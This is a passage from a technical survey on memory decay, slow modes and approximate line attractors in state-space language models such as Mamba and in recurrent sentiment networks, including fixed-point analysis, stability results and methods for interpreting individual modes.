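| 1 | 83.6 | not reported |
| 0 | 72.1 | 81.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 83.2 | 93.4 |

With two layers, the integrator accounted for the entire gain. It helped most with 256 pairs, where accuracy rose from 36.0% to 56.4%. The zero component made no difference with two layers but added almost ten points with four. The best model used both. There is no result for the integrator alone at four layers, so how much each contributed is unknown.

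The test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so the experiment did not expose the integrator to the overload that Chen and colleagues describe. A component that can never forget should be especially vulnerable to overload on long texts, unless the model learns to write to it very sparingly.

### Too little forgetting or too much recency

Both diagnoses could be true of the same model. If some heads retain nearly everything and many others lose their contents within a few dozen tokens, the first group can fill up with interference while the second loses information the model still needs. The MambaExtend results give some support to this. The method was supposed to slow forgetting, but according to Lu and colleagues, its fitted factors for Δ were above 1 in some cases, so part of the network worked better when it forgot faster.

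When LongMamba skips a token, the old state does not decay and nothing is added to it. Token filtering therefore reduces both decay and interference, and either reduction could explain the improvement. The same is true of DeciMamba.

Differences between the models probably matter too. Most of the evidence for rapid fading comes from the original Mamba, which has 16 state components per channel, and most of the evidence for overload comes from Mamba-2, which has 128. A model with a larger state can more easily do well in training without learning to forget. The reported training lengths of the public Mamba-2 models also differ. Chen and colleagues give 8,000 tokens for the three smaller models, and Ye and colleagues give 2,000 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A text of 8,000 tokens may therefore be within the training length of the smaller models but four times that of the larger one.

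An experiment could distinguish overload from fading by changing decay and input strength separately, in the same heads of the same model, and recording accuracy for passkeys at every position. If overload is the problem, weaker input or faster decay in the slowest heads should restore recall of recent passkeys. If fading is the problem, slower decay should restore recall of old passkeys even when input strength stays the same.

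These intervention experiments show that decay affects what a model can recall, which measuring the spectrum alone could not show. They reveal less about what the slow modes contain, because they alter whole layers, heads or channels and measure only the model's answers. In the polarized Mamba, for example, the integrator in each channel holds one number, a weighted sum over as many as 256 key-value pairs. Better recall does not show whether that number represents the values, the keys or something simpler that helps the other components, such as a count of the pairs processed so far.

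## Whether a near-unit mode is a line attractor

A mode can have a long memory without being a line attractor. Ságodi and colleagues define a line attractor strictly, as a line of exact fixed points that attracts nearby states. The best evidence that networks trained on language come close to this is Maheswaranathan and colleagues' work on sentiment in reviews. Most of their tests also apply to a linear recurrence, where algebra gives exact answers to several of them.

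### The tests on sentiment networks

The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One was the plain ("vanilla") RNN, and the other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN, use gates to control what the state keeps. They trained each kind on three datasets: Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews.

To find fixed points, they set the input to zero and searched for states that barely change in one step. With F for the network's update and N for the number of units, the search minimizes

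$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

and accepts a state as an approximate fixed point if q is below 10⁻⁸. It found about 500 such states for each architecture.

If the networks use a line attractor, these states should lie along a curve that runs in the direction of the readout weights, and they did. Without input, the state should also move quickly to the curve and stay there. From random starting points, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

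The hypothesis makes two further predictions: positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and these pushes should add up along the curve. To test them, the researchers replaced the network near each fixed point with its best linear approximation. A word x that arrives k steps before the end then contributes

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a\,(\ell_a^{\top} J x)$$

to the final state. J gives the immediate effect of an input, ℓₐ measures how much of that effect enters mode a, and rₐ is the direction in which the mode holds it. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two lasted about 100, and the rest faded faster. With reviews of about 175 words, the slowest mode could therefore carry most of an opening word's effect to the end. Positive and negative words entered this mode with opposite signs, neutral words hardly entered it, and its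 direction r matched that of the curve.

The linear approximation is accurate only locally. A single linearized step missed the true state by about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearized LSTM classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task does not require much nonlinearity. On IMDB, a classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5%, higher than any of the four networks. The vanilla network was also an exception on Yelp, where it had an unstable oscillation.

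### Negation and emphasis

A running total of word scores cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review, and the accuracy of their best GRU fell by about four points, to roughly the level of the classifier that ignores word order. The line attractor therefore accounts for only part of the network's accuracy.

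They found it by measuring how much each word changes the network's response to the next one. The words with large effects included negators such as "not" and intensifiers such as "extremely". These words push the state off the line, and it returns over the next 5 to 10 tokens. While the state is off the line, other words affect it differently, so "bad" after "not" no longer moves it in the usual negative direction. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance in these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. When they removed these directions from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up the scores of single words.

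The GRU also gave extra weight to both ends of a review. Its learned starting state lies off the line and amplifies the first words, much as the word "extremely" would. The last words count for more because part of each word's immediate effect takes about 50 tokens to fade. Adding all these effects to the simple classifier raised its accuracy from 93.6% to 95.6%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU.

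A single linear recurrence with fixed weights cannot do this, because each input's contribution does not depend on the current state. A stack of layers can do it in steps. A fast mode or a short convolution in an early layer can combine "not" and "bad", and the nonlinear step that follows can turn the pair into a mildly positive feature. A slow mode in a later layer can then add that feature to its total. Unlike the GRU, which keeps the total and the recent context in one state vector, a stacked model can keep them in different layers.

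### Fixed points of a diagonal recurrence

With zero input, a fixed point of a diagonal recurrence must satisfy hₙ = λₙhₙ for every mode n, or

$$(1-\lambda_n)\,h_n = 0 .$$

A fixed point must satisfy (1 − λₙ)hₙ = 0 for every mode. If every decay factor has magnitude below 1, then 1 − λₙ is never zero, so every hₙ must be zero. The zero state is therefore the only fixed point, and every other state converges to it because the magnitude of each mode is multiplied by |λₙ| at each step. This holds even for λ = 0.999999.

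If one real mode has λ = 1 and all the others have magnitudes below 1, then at a fixed point that mode can take any value and the others must be zero. The fixed points form a line, the other modes decay towards it, and a displacement along it persists, so it is a line attractor in the strict sense. If the model stores the mode as a complex number, the fixed points form a plane, but the output depends on only one direction in it. The recurrence must also have a diagonal form. In a chain of two integrators, any nonzero value in the first makes the second grow forever, so states off the line of fixed points do not converge to it.

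A mode that rotates without fading has λ = e^(iθ) with a nonzero phase. Since 1 − λ is not zero, its only fixed point is the zero state. Every other state circles the origin at a constant distance. The mode loses no information, but it has no line of fixed points. It also has no attracting cycle, because a state pushed to a larger circle stays there.

The numerical search used on the sentiment networks would not distinguish λ = 0.999 from λ = 1. Suppose a layer has 256 modes, all at zero except one with λ = 0.999 and value h. One step changes the state by 0.001h, so q is below 10⁻⁸ whenever |h| is less than 1.6. The search would report a segment of approximate fixed points, although the only exact one is h = 0.

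The length of this segment also depends on the arbitrary scale of the state. Multiplying a mode's input weight by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the segment then covers only a tenth of the former range of outputs. The threshold has a clearer meaning in a nonlinear network whose units stay between −1 and 1.

### The other predictions

The state moves quickly to a line only if the other modes fade much faster than the slow one. In the sentiment networks, the slowest mode lasted about ten times as long as the next. A layer with time constants of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 has the same tenfold gap, but many designs start without such a gap. In a channel of S4D-Lin, all modes fade at the same rate, so the state approaches zero as fast as it approaches the axis of the one mode that does not rotate. In the LRU's layers for Path-X, every mode starts with a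 time constant of at least 1,000 steps, so each layer has hundreds of slow directions.

The input weights determine whether positive and negative words push a mode in opposite directions, and the readout weights determine whether the readout uses that mode. Both sets of weights have to be learned.

The last prediction, that inputs add up along the line, holds better in a linear recurrence than in the networks that inspired it. A real mode with λ = 0.999 sums its inputs the same way at every state, and because the linear description is exact, no approximation errors accumulate over a review.

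### Which designs can reach 1

Common formulas keep the decay factor below 1. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), for example, defines Mamba's layer with strictly positive decay-rate coefficients. Other designs set the factor to exactly 1. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, point out that each unit of the original LSTM, which had no forget gate, is a built-in line attractor that no choice of parameters can destroy.

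| Design | Decay factor | Can it equal 1? | Input factor as the decay factor nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, Mamba | e^(Δa), real part of a below 0 | no | goes to 0 if Δ shrinks, to Δ if a shrinks |
| LRU | exp(−e^ν + iθ) | no | goes to 0 with the starting normalization |
| Griffin | α^(8r), α and r between 0 and 1 | no | goes to 0 |
| Mamba with a rate fixed at 0 (polarization) | 1 | yes | Δ |
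| LSTM without a forget gate | 1 | yes | set by the input gate |
| DeltaNet | 1 in every direction except k | yes | 0 in those directions |

The last column matters because an integrator needs more than a line of fixed points. If Griffin's factor reached 1, the mode would keep any value forever, but no input could change it.

Unusually, DeltaNet has a continuous attractor when a single token repeats. The part of the state along that token's vector k converges to a fixed value, and the part perpendicular to k does not change. A token with a different k changes some of the stored values. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay that removes the attractor.

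Rounding can make a decay factor exactly 1 even when the formulas keep it below 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, and anything above about 0.998 rounds to 1. If a program stored decay factors in this format, every real positive mode with a time constant above about 512 steps would become a perfect integrator. In 32-bit arithmetic, the time constant would have to exceed 33 million steps. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) report in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that the public Mamba models were trained in 32-bit precision.

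### A repeated token in a stack of selective layers

A language model contains dozens of selective layers with nonlinear steps between them. The argument below, which does not come from a published paper, shows that when the same token repeats, the whole stack in models such as Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 cannot have a line of fixed points that no single layer has.

Let each layer update its state by

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + v_t ,$$

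where Aₜ is a diagonal matrix of decay factors with magnitudes below 1. Assume that Aₜ and vₜ depend continuously on the layer's current input and on nothing else, and that the layer's output depends continuously on its current input and state. Mamba's short convolution fits if we treat the last few inputs as a small extra state that empties itself after a few tokens.

The first layer receives the same input at every step, so its A and v are constant. Its state converges to (I − A)⁻¹v from any starting point, and its output converges too. The second layer therefore receives an input that settles down, and its own Aₜ and vₜ approach constants A\* and v\*. Let h\* = (I − A\*)⁻¹v\*, and let dₜ be the distance of the state from h\*. Then

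$$d_t = A_t\,d_{t-1} + (A_t - A^*)\,h^* + (v_t - v^*) .$$

The last two terms shrink to zero, and Aₜ eventually shrinks every component by at least a fixed proportion at each step, so dₜ also goes to zero. The same reasoning applies to each higher layer in turn. For any repeated token, the whole stack therefore has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state converges to it.

Convergence can take more tokens than any text contains. In Mamba-2 370M, Chen and colleagues found heads whose retention implies time constants of more than two million tokens. The upper layers receive a changing input until the slow modes in the lower layers settle. This may partly explain why a text made only of line breaks produced sudden changes in some of that model's states.

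### The decay factors of the whole stack

The same assumptions determine how a small change to the state develops. Put the states of all the layers into one long vector. At a given token, a layer's new state depends on its own old state and on those of the layers below it, but not on those above. For three layers, the matrix of derivatives from the old state to the new one is

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} A_t^{(1)} & 0 & 0 \\ * & A_t^{(2)} & 0 \\ * & * & A_t^{(3)} \end{pmatrix},$$

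where the stars stand for effects of lower layers on higher ones. The eigenvalues of such a block triangular matrix are those of its diagonal blocks, so they are exactly the layers' decay factors at that token. Multiplying the matrices for several tokens gives another matrix of this form, with the products of the decay factors on its diagonal. A mode's retention over a stretch of text is therefore an eigenvalue of the full nonlinear model's Jacobian over that stretch. (The block Jacobians that Chae measured are different, because they relate a block's outputs to its inputs.)

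The eigenvectors are less simple. Take two layers with one mode each, decay factors 0.999 and 0.9, and an effect of 0.5 from the first layer's old state on the second layer's new state:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.999 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.999 is (1, 5.05). A perturbation along it decays with a time constant of 1,000 steps, even though most of the perturbation is in the second layer, whose own mode has a time constant of less than 10 steps. The second layer changes slowly because its input from the first layer changes slowly. A slowly changing direction in a layer's activity therefore doesn't show that the layer itself has a slow mode.

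The argument fails for models with attention over the entire past, because their state grows with every token. It still holds for attention over a fixed window, as in Griffin, since the window eventually contains only the repeated token. The argument also assumes that the input does not depend on the model's output. When a language model generates text, each output becomes the next input, and this loop can have attractors that the layers alone do not.

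### Which token counts as no input

The search for fixed points in the sentiment networks used a vector of zeros as the neutral input. The average word vector was almost zero, so this was a natural choice, and linearizing around the average instead gave the same results. In the later study, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo followed the network's response to a modifier over a run of padding tokens.

A selective model has no equally obvious choice of neutral input, because each token sets its own decay factors. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) describes uninformative tokens in Mamba as having small step sizes, but a token that is neutral for one channel may have a large step size in another. A zero vector writes nothing into the first layer, but the decay still depends on the learned constant in the step size, and the vector doesn't correspond to any token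 in real text.

A small step size also does not guarantee neutrality over a long run. In the ten-token example of counting evidence with Mamba, the mode with small steps and an amplified readout has a readout of about 3 after three pieces of evidence. A single filler token changes this by about 0.01, but a thousand of them raise it to 12, because filler moves the readout toward a fixed point of 100. If filler had an input of 0 instead of 1, the same thousand tokens would lower the readout to 2.7.

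One practical test is to start from states that occur in real text, repeat a candidate token for as long as the memory should last, and compare the mode's drift with the effect of one informative token. The reported result should include the token and the number of repetitions, since a mode can pass with line breaks but fail with commas.

### Nonlinear networks are approximate too

By the strict standard, the sentiment networks fail as well. A time constant of 1,000 tokens means that the state drifts along the line, so most of the 500 fixed points are only points of very slow movement. Exact lines of fixed points are fragile, as a small example from Ságodi and colleagues shows. Two units inhibit each other according to

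$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + \max(0,\,1-w x_2), \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + \max(0,\,1-w x_1) .$$

At w = 1, every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither value negative is a fixed point. At w = 0.99, only the midpoint is still a fixed point, and states drift towards it with a time constant of 100. At w = 1.01, the midpoint is unstable, and states drift to one of the two ends of the segment.

Ságodi and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that if the line is bounded and attracts nearby states, a small change to the system leaves a slow manifold, a nearby curve that still attracts states and along which they move only slowly. The average error of a stored value after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the curve. For a linear mode that holds values between −1 and 1, the highest speed is 1 − λ per step. At λ = 0.999, the bound after 175 steps is 0.175, and the largest actual error is 0.16.

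One definition of an approximate continuous attractor is a system with a slow manifold, where states off the manifold return to it much faster than states on it drift along it. A real mode with λ = 0.999 meets this definition over a bounded range if the layer's other modes decay fast enough. In this respect it is like the slow mode of a sentiment network.

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember a direction, either by adding up turns or by holding a target's position. All the solutions they examined had a slow ring of states, most often with several stable fixed points on it. Over the training length of 256 steps, the speed of drift bounded the error. After a very long time, each state had settled at one of the stable points, so the networks kept a coarse version of the direction indefinitely, and those with more stable points made smaller errors. By contrast, a linear mode with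 λ below 1 has only one stable point, so it eventually loses everything, including the sign of the stored value.

### Solving the task without a line

The state also fades to a single fixed point in some nonlinear networks. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two patterns separated by a delay. In 703 of them, each memory had its own fixed point. In another 534, the state moved along a slow manifold towards a fixed point that encoded nothing. The rest used cycles or a mixture.

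The 534 networks resemble a layer of leaky modes. They could tolerate delays up to twice the training length, after which their memory gradually failed. But they withstood much more noise in the first pattern than the networks with separate fixed points did, even when the noise had over ten times the pattern's variance. In those with separate fixed points, modest noise could send the state to the wrong one, where it stayed. This result comes from one task and one unusual training method, and it concerns noise in the stimulus, not in the state.

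Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether integration requires marginally stable points. In their task, a network receives two noisy inputs and a cue, and must output the running sum of the input that the cue selects. All 40 of their ordinary networks learned lines of approximate fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks with a penalty on activity that could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. These networks computed the sum with oscillations instead of moving along slow points. They usually did worse than the ordinary networks under the training conditions, but one of them did moderately better under strong noise and still worked on longer trials.

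The results show that a network can sum its inputs without a line attractor, but that ordinary training strongly favours line attractors. The penalized networks needed the penalty to find a different solution, and there were only two of them per task.

A linear layer can also sum accurately over a limited stretch without a nearly perfect integrator. Give one mode λ = 0.999 and a total weight of 2, and another λ² (about 0.998) and a weight of −1. The response k steps after an input is

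$$2\lambda^k-\lambda^{2k} = 1-(1-\lambda^k)^2 .$$

After 175 steps the readout is still at 97% of its first value, compared with 84% for the first mode alone. The readout compensates for most of the mode's leak, so accurate summing in a layer's output doesn't imply that any one mode sums that accurately.

### Noise, drift and errors in the parameters

Park and colleagues distinguish noise in the state from noise in the parameters, which changes the update rule itself. The table compares how each affects a perfect integrator and a leaky one. The state noise is drawn independently at each step, with a standard deviation of 1.

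| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a stored value left after 175 steps | 100% | 84% |
| Share left after 10,000 steps | 100% | 0.005% |
| Accumulated noise after 175 steps | 13 | 12 |
| Accumulated noise after 10,000 steps | 100 | 22 |
| Time constant if λ falls by 0.0005 | 2,000 | 667 |
| If λ rises by 0.0005 | the state explodes | time constant of 2,000 |

The leak limits the noise but does not make an old value easier to recover, because the value fades faster than the noise saturates. The perfect integrator has the better signal-to-noise ratio at every delay, but noise and real input can make its state arbitrarily large, which may disrupt the layers that read it. Unlike either mode, a nonlinear network with separate stable points returns to the same point after a small disturbance, so noise doesn't accumulate until a large enough disturbance moves the state to another point.

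Neuroscientists doubt that brains contain exact continuous attractors mainly because synapses change constantly, which introduces errors in the parameters. In a nonlinear network, a time constant of 1,000 steps requires many weights to together bring an eigenvalue within about 0.001 of 1. The LRU's memory is robust to such errors because its design gives up the exact line of fixed points. Each mode's time constant depends on its own parameter ν, so a small error in ν changes the time constant by only a small percentage and can't make the state explode.

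Park and colleagues propose attracting cycles as another remedy. A disturbance along such a cycle permanently shifts the phase, so the network can store information in it, and small changes to the parameters do not destroy the cycle. A rotating linear mode with |λ| = 1 also stores a phase, but if |λ| falls slightly below 1, the state spirals to zero.

### What the Lyapunov exponent establishes

A Lyapunov exponent measures the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. For the state of a Mamba layer, the largest exponent is

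$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\ln\Big\lVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} A_t \Big\rVert .$$

Halloran and colleagues prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent is never above zero in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2. With diagonal matrices, the decay factors are all between 0 and 1, so their product cannot grow. A mode with a constant decay factor λ and time constant τ has an exponent of ln λ, or −1/τ. The exponent is −0.001 for a time constant of 1,000 steps and zero for a perfect integrator.

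The theorem therefore rules out chaos within a layer, but it doesn't show whether the layer has long or short memory, or whether it has a line attractor. Halloran and colleagues also say that nearby trajectories eventually converge to the same fixed point or cycle when the exponent is zero or below. This need not happen when the exponent is exactly zero, because a perfect integrator keeps two different states apart forever.

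One study tested whether Mamba tolerates rounding errors from 16-bit arithmetic. Errors that don't grow exponentially can still be amplified considerably. A constant error in the input grows a thousandfold in a mode with λ = 0.999 and without limit in a perfect integrator. In practice the errors seem harmless. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, switching to the two common 16-bit formats changed Mamba's accuracy by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text.

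Their proof covers one layer, but it extends to the whole stack because of the block triangular form. If all decay factors stay below some ρ less than 1 and the effects between layers are bounded, the size of a small change to the state of an L-layer model is at most a constant times k^(L−1)ρᵏ after k tokens. The change can grow at first as it passes up through the layers, but it eventually fades. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) instead gives energy-based stability conditions that a developer can check during training and encourage with a penalty.

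### Whether "designed" is the right word

Over the length of a review, a real mode with λ = 0.999 behaves much like the slow mode of a sentiment network. Both add up their inputs, and both lose about a sixth of an opening word's effect after 175 words. Both can reasonably be called approximate line attractors when the other modes decay much faster. The unqualified term "line attractor" fits designs that fix λ at 1.

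Models differ in how much of this comes from the designer. In polarized Mamba, the designer fixes the integrator, and training cannot remove it. S4 and the LRU start with many slow modes, but most of them rotate, and training can change how long they last. In ordinary Mamba, the designer provides only a gate that can stay nearly closed. Whether a mode holds its state across a paragraph depends on the step sizes the model has learned to compute for each word, so such a mode is more learned than designed.

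Setting a mode's decay factor to 1 before training guarantees only that the mode will keep a sum, and that sum does not yet represent anything. In the sentiment networks, training determined the slow direction together with how inputs move the state along it and how the readout uses it, so finding that direction immediately suggested its function.

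## What can be read from a slow mode

A linear layer's decay factors show which of its modes are slow, but not what information those modes hold. Finding this out requires tracing which tokens change a mode and how its value affects the model's output.

### A procedure for one mode

A mode's state is the sum of everything that past tokens wrote into it, reduced by the decay since then:

$$h_{n,t} = \sum_{s\le t} r_n(s,t)\; w_{n,s} .$$

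w is what token s adds to mode n, and r is the share of w that remains at token t. r is the product of the mode's decay factors at the tokens after s, up to and including t. In S4 and the LRU, w is the input weight times the layer's input. In Mamba's released code, w is Δₛ·bₙ,ₛ·xₛ. The analysis of the sentiment networks also applies to these models, as follows.

1. Run the model on ordinary text and multiply the mode's decay factors over stretches of, say, 200 tokens. Keep the mode only if it retains a sizeable share over most stretches.
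2. Choose a position where the output matters, and list the tokens with the largest remaining contributions, r times w, along with the words around them. Look for something they have in common.
3. Multiply the mode's state by its readout weight, and follow the result through the layer's output matrix to see which features or output words it raises or lowers.
4. Predict how the output will change if the mode takes its average value, or if one adds a known amount to it at a particular token. Then make the change and compare.

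Replacing a mode's value with its average is better than setting it to zero, because a mode can contain a constant offset, like the one that dominated the state of Wang's single-layer model. Zeroing the mode would remove that offset along with the information. It also helps to repeat the intervention on another mode with similar retention and a similar effect on the output, since almost any large change will do some damage.

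The first steps are much easier than in the sentiment networks, where the researchers had to find fixed points and compute the eigenvectors at each one. In a diagonal recurrence, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so mode 17 is the 17th number in the state. Fixed points are not needed, because the decay factors can depend on the layer's input but not on its state. The sum above is exact for the same reason.

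### A toy sentiment model

Suppose a one-layer model processes 100-word restaurant reviews and has two slow modes, A with λ = 0.995 and B with λ = 0.999. Over 100 words, A retains 61% of an input and B retains 90%, so both pass the first step.

Listing the writes separates them. Every word adds 1 to mode B, so B is a word counter. Only evaluative words change mode A. In one review they contribute the following:

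| Word | Position | Write to mode A | Share left at word 100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 10 | +1.0 | 64% | +0.64 |
| friendly | 40 | +0.8 | 74% | +0.59 |
| awful | 90 | −1.5 | 95% | −1.43 |
| Total | | +0.3 | | −0.20 |

The readout multiplies A by 2, does not use B, and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function. It gives this review a 40% chance of being positive. A perfect integrator with the same weights would give 65%, so the leak changes the prediction from positive to negative.

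This reading can be tested. Swapping "great" and "awful" should raise the probability to 76%. Adding 0.5 to mode A just after word 50 should raise it to 59%, because 0.39 of the added amount remains at the end. Changing mode B should have no effect, although B has the longer memory and its state is 95 at the end of the review, so choosing the slowest mode or the one with the largest state would have meant studying the wrong mode.

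Trained models are harder to read because their modes overlap, their weights can change with the token, and they have many layers.

### Modes that have to be read together

If a layer has two modes with decay factors of 0.99 and 0.98, input weights of 1, and readout weights of +1 and −1, its response k steps after an input is 0.99ᵏ − 0.98ᵏ.

| Steps since the input | Both modes | Only λ = 0.99 | Only λ = 0.98 |
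|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | −0.82 |
| 69 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 300 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.002 |

Together, the two modes respond most to the input from about 69 steps ago, which neither does alone. Removing one mode at a time is misleading here because it mostly changes the response to the newest input, which the complete layer ignores. Computing the kernel of the whole layer avoids this mistake, as does removing modes in groups when they have similar decay factors and receive similar inputs.

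The size of a mode's state also has no meaning by itself, because multiplying the input weight by a nonzero constant and dividing the readout weight by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The constant can be −1, so a mode that rises with every positive word can contribute the same amount to the output as one that falls with every positive word. Modes can be compared only by the product of the two weights or by their contribution to the output.

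Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem when they looked for a predicted mechanism in trained layers (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, 2026). One weight matrix can rotate the features and the next can undo the rotation, so a layer can implement the mechanism without containing the predicted weights. They therefore compared only those products of weight matrices that such rotations leave unchanged.

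Equal decay factors make the ambiguity worse. In a Mamba-2 head, the state is a matrix H, and all of it decays by the same number a at each token:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + x_t b_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t .$$

For any invertible matrix M, replacing b with Mb and c with (M⁻¹)ᵀc changes the coordinates of the state but not its decay or its output. Suppose one component adds up positive words and another adds up negative words. Their difference measures sentiment, and their sum measures the amount of emotional language. All four quantities decay at the same rate, so the decay factor cannot be used to determine which of them the model uses. Mamba-2 passes b and c through a nonlinear function, which may cause training to favor some axes, but the decay does not single out any. In Mamba-1, the 16 components of a channel generally have different decay rates, so the axes are well defined.

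### Writes that depend on the context

In a selective model, the same word can write strongly to the state in one place and weakly in another. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could in principle have stored one entry and ignored the rest, but accuracy fell as the phone book grew. When the researchers put a marker word in front of the right entry, the larger model's accuracy on long phone books more than doubled.

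They then copied the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number from the marked prompt to the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to what it was with the marker, and copying in the other direction removed the marker's benefit. Multiplying those step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or, with a factor below 1, close to zero.

Without the marker, a linear classifier could not reliably tell the right entry from the others using the token vectors until nearly ten layers in, or using the step sizes until several layers after that. A slow mode in a lower layer probably stores right and wrong entries about equally strongly, so its largest writes would reveal little about the task. Yarden and colleagues did not measure the decay of individual modes. Their intervention also changes writing and forgetting together, since a larger step size erases more of the old state.

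The readout weights change with the token. A mode can hold a total for 500 tokens and affect the output only at the one token where its readout weight is nonzero. An ablation that measures average loss over a long text could easily miss this effect.

### Nonlinear steps and token contributions

Beyond the first layer, a mode sums features of words in context. For example, after an earlier layer has processed "not bad", "bad" may appear on the list of positive writes. The list therefore needs to include the surrounding words, and even then it shows where a write occurred but not which earlier tokens produced it.

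*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits the output of a Mamba layer into one contribution from each earlier token. The recurrence alone would allow an exact split, but Mamba first mixes neighbouring tokens with a short convolution and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. LaTIM approximates the result by applying the function to each token's part separately. When Pitorro and Treviso retrained Mamba without the function, the split became exact and performance on their tasks stayed about the same.

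In a copying task, each output token has one correct source token. The best version of LaTIM for Mamba-2 scored 0.98 at distinguishing these sources from other tokens (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 for earlier methods. For Mamba-1 the improvement was smaller, from 0.84 to 0.88.

LaTIM uses decay factors only in the product that links two tokens, and it sums over all modes of a channel or head. Restricting this sum to one mode would give the list of writes needed for the second step, although the convolution would blur each write over a few tokens.

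### Different spectra for the same task

A network's decay spectrum doesn't identify the computation it performs. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained small nonlinear networks to combine two input pulses by the logical rules AND, OR and XOR, or to remember which of two inputs had last received a pulse. She trained more than 20 networks for each combination of task and kind of starting matrix. Networks that had learned the same task could have different eigenvalue distributions and correspondingly different dynamics, including steady levels and oscillations.

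A stable linear recurrence cannot have eigenvalues outside the unit circle, because they would make its state grow without limit. Some of Jarne's nonlinear networks had such eigenvalues, but the nonlinear function kept their activity bounded. Linear models can still build similar kernels from different sets of modes, as S4's full and diagonal matrices do.

The opposite extreme is a linear network that learns only to integrate. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) analyses such networks trained on white noise. If the initial weights are small, a few equations describe the learning by tracking a single eigenvalue that separates from the rest. Finding the slow mode is then almost enough to explain the network. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so there is little reason to expect a slow mode to explain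 it as fully.

### Selecting features by their decay

Most interpretability work on Mamba makes little use of decay rates. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest exception. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the tested models completed correctly. They removed the contribution of the subject's tokens to the last token in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The probability fell consistently when they did this in the later middle layers.

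They then sorted each layer's features by learned decay rate. Removing only the slowest third's contributions had nearly the same effect as removing all of them, while removing the fastest third's had little or no effect. This pattern was specific to the subject. For contributions from the first token, the last token or the words that name the relation, removing the slow or fast third had similar effects.

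The result fits the idea that slow features carry facts between tokens, but it partly follows from the decay rates themselves. If the fast features have lost the subject by the last token, removing their contributions removes almost no information about it. Endy and colleagues ranked the features by the learned rate alone, without the step size, and used short sentences as prompts, so a feature could rank among the slowest third and still retain nothing after a paragraph. They call this analysis correlational, and slow features might differ from fast ones in other ways, such as how strongly they affect the output.

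In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) used decay only as a side comparison. They looked for Mamba-2 heads whose step sizes rise sharply at the marker that begins a text. When they silenced these heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, its success at retrieving a hidden item fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none. Another set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions just after the marker. A successful ablation therefore shows that a component matters, but not that it is the only one responsible.

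Four other methods of finding such units, including one based on the learned decay rate, had only 7% to 15% overlap with the original selection, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Slow units can therefore be mostly different from units with distinctive step sizes.

Changing the step sizes in the selected heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. This does not necessarily contradict the phone-book experiment, in which step sizes at ten tokens determined accuracy, because the two experiments measured different things. Jiang and Zhang measured the prediction of ordinary text near the start and at line breaks, whereas recalling one phone number depends heavily on how strongly the model stored ten particular digits.

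### Reading the whole state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second Mamba to reconstruct input text from the final state of a frozen Mamba model, without first dividing that state into slow and fast modes. For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

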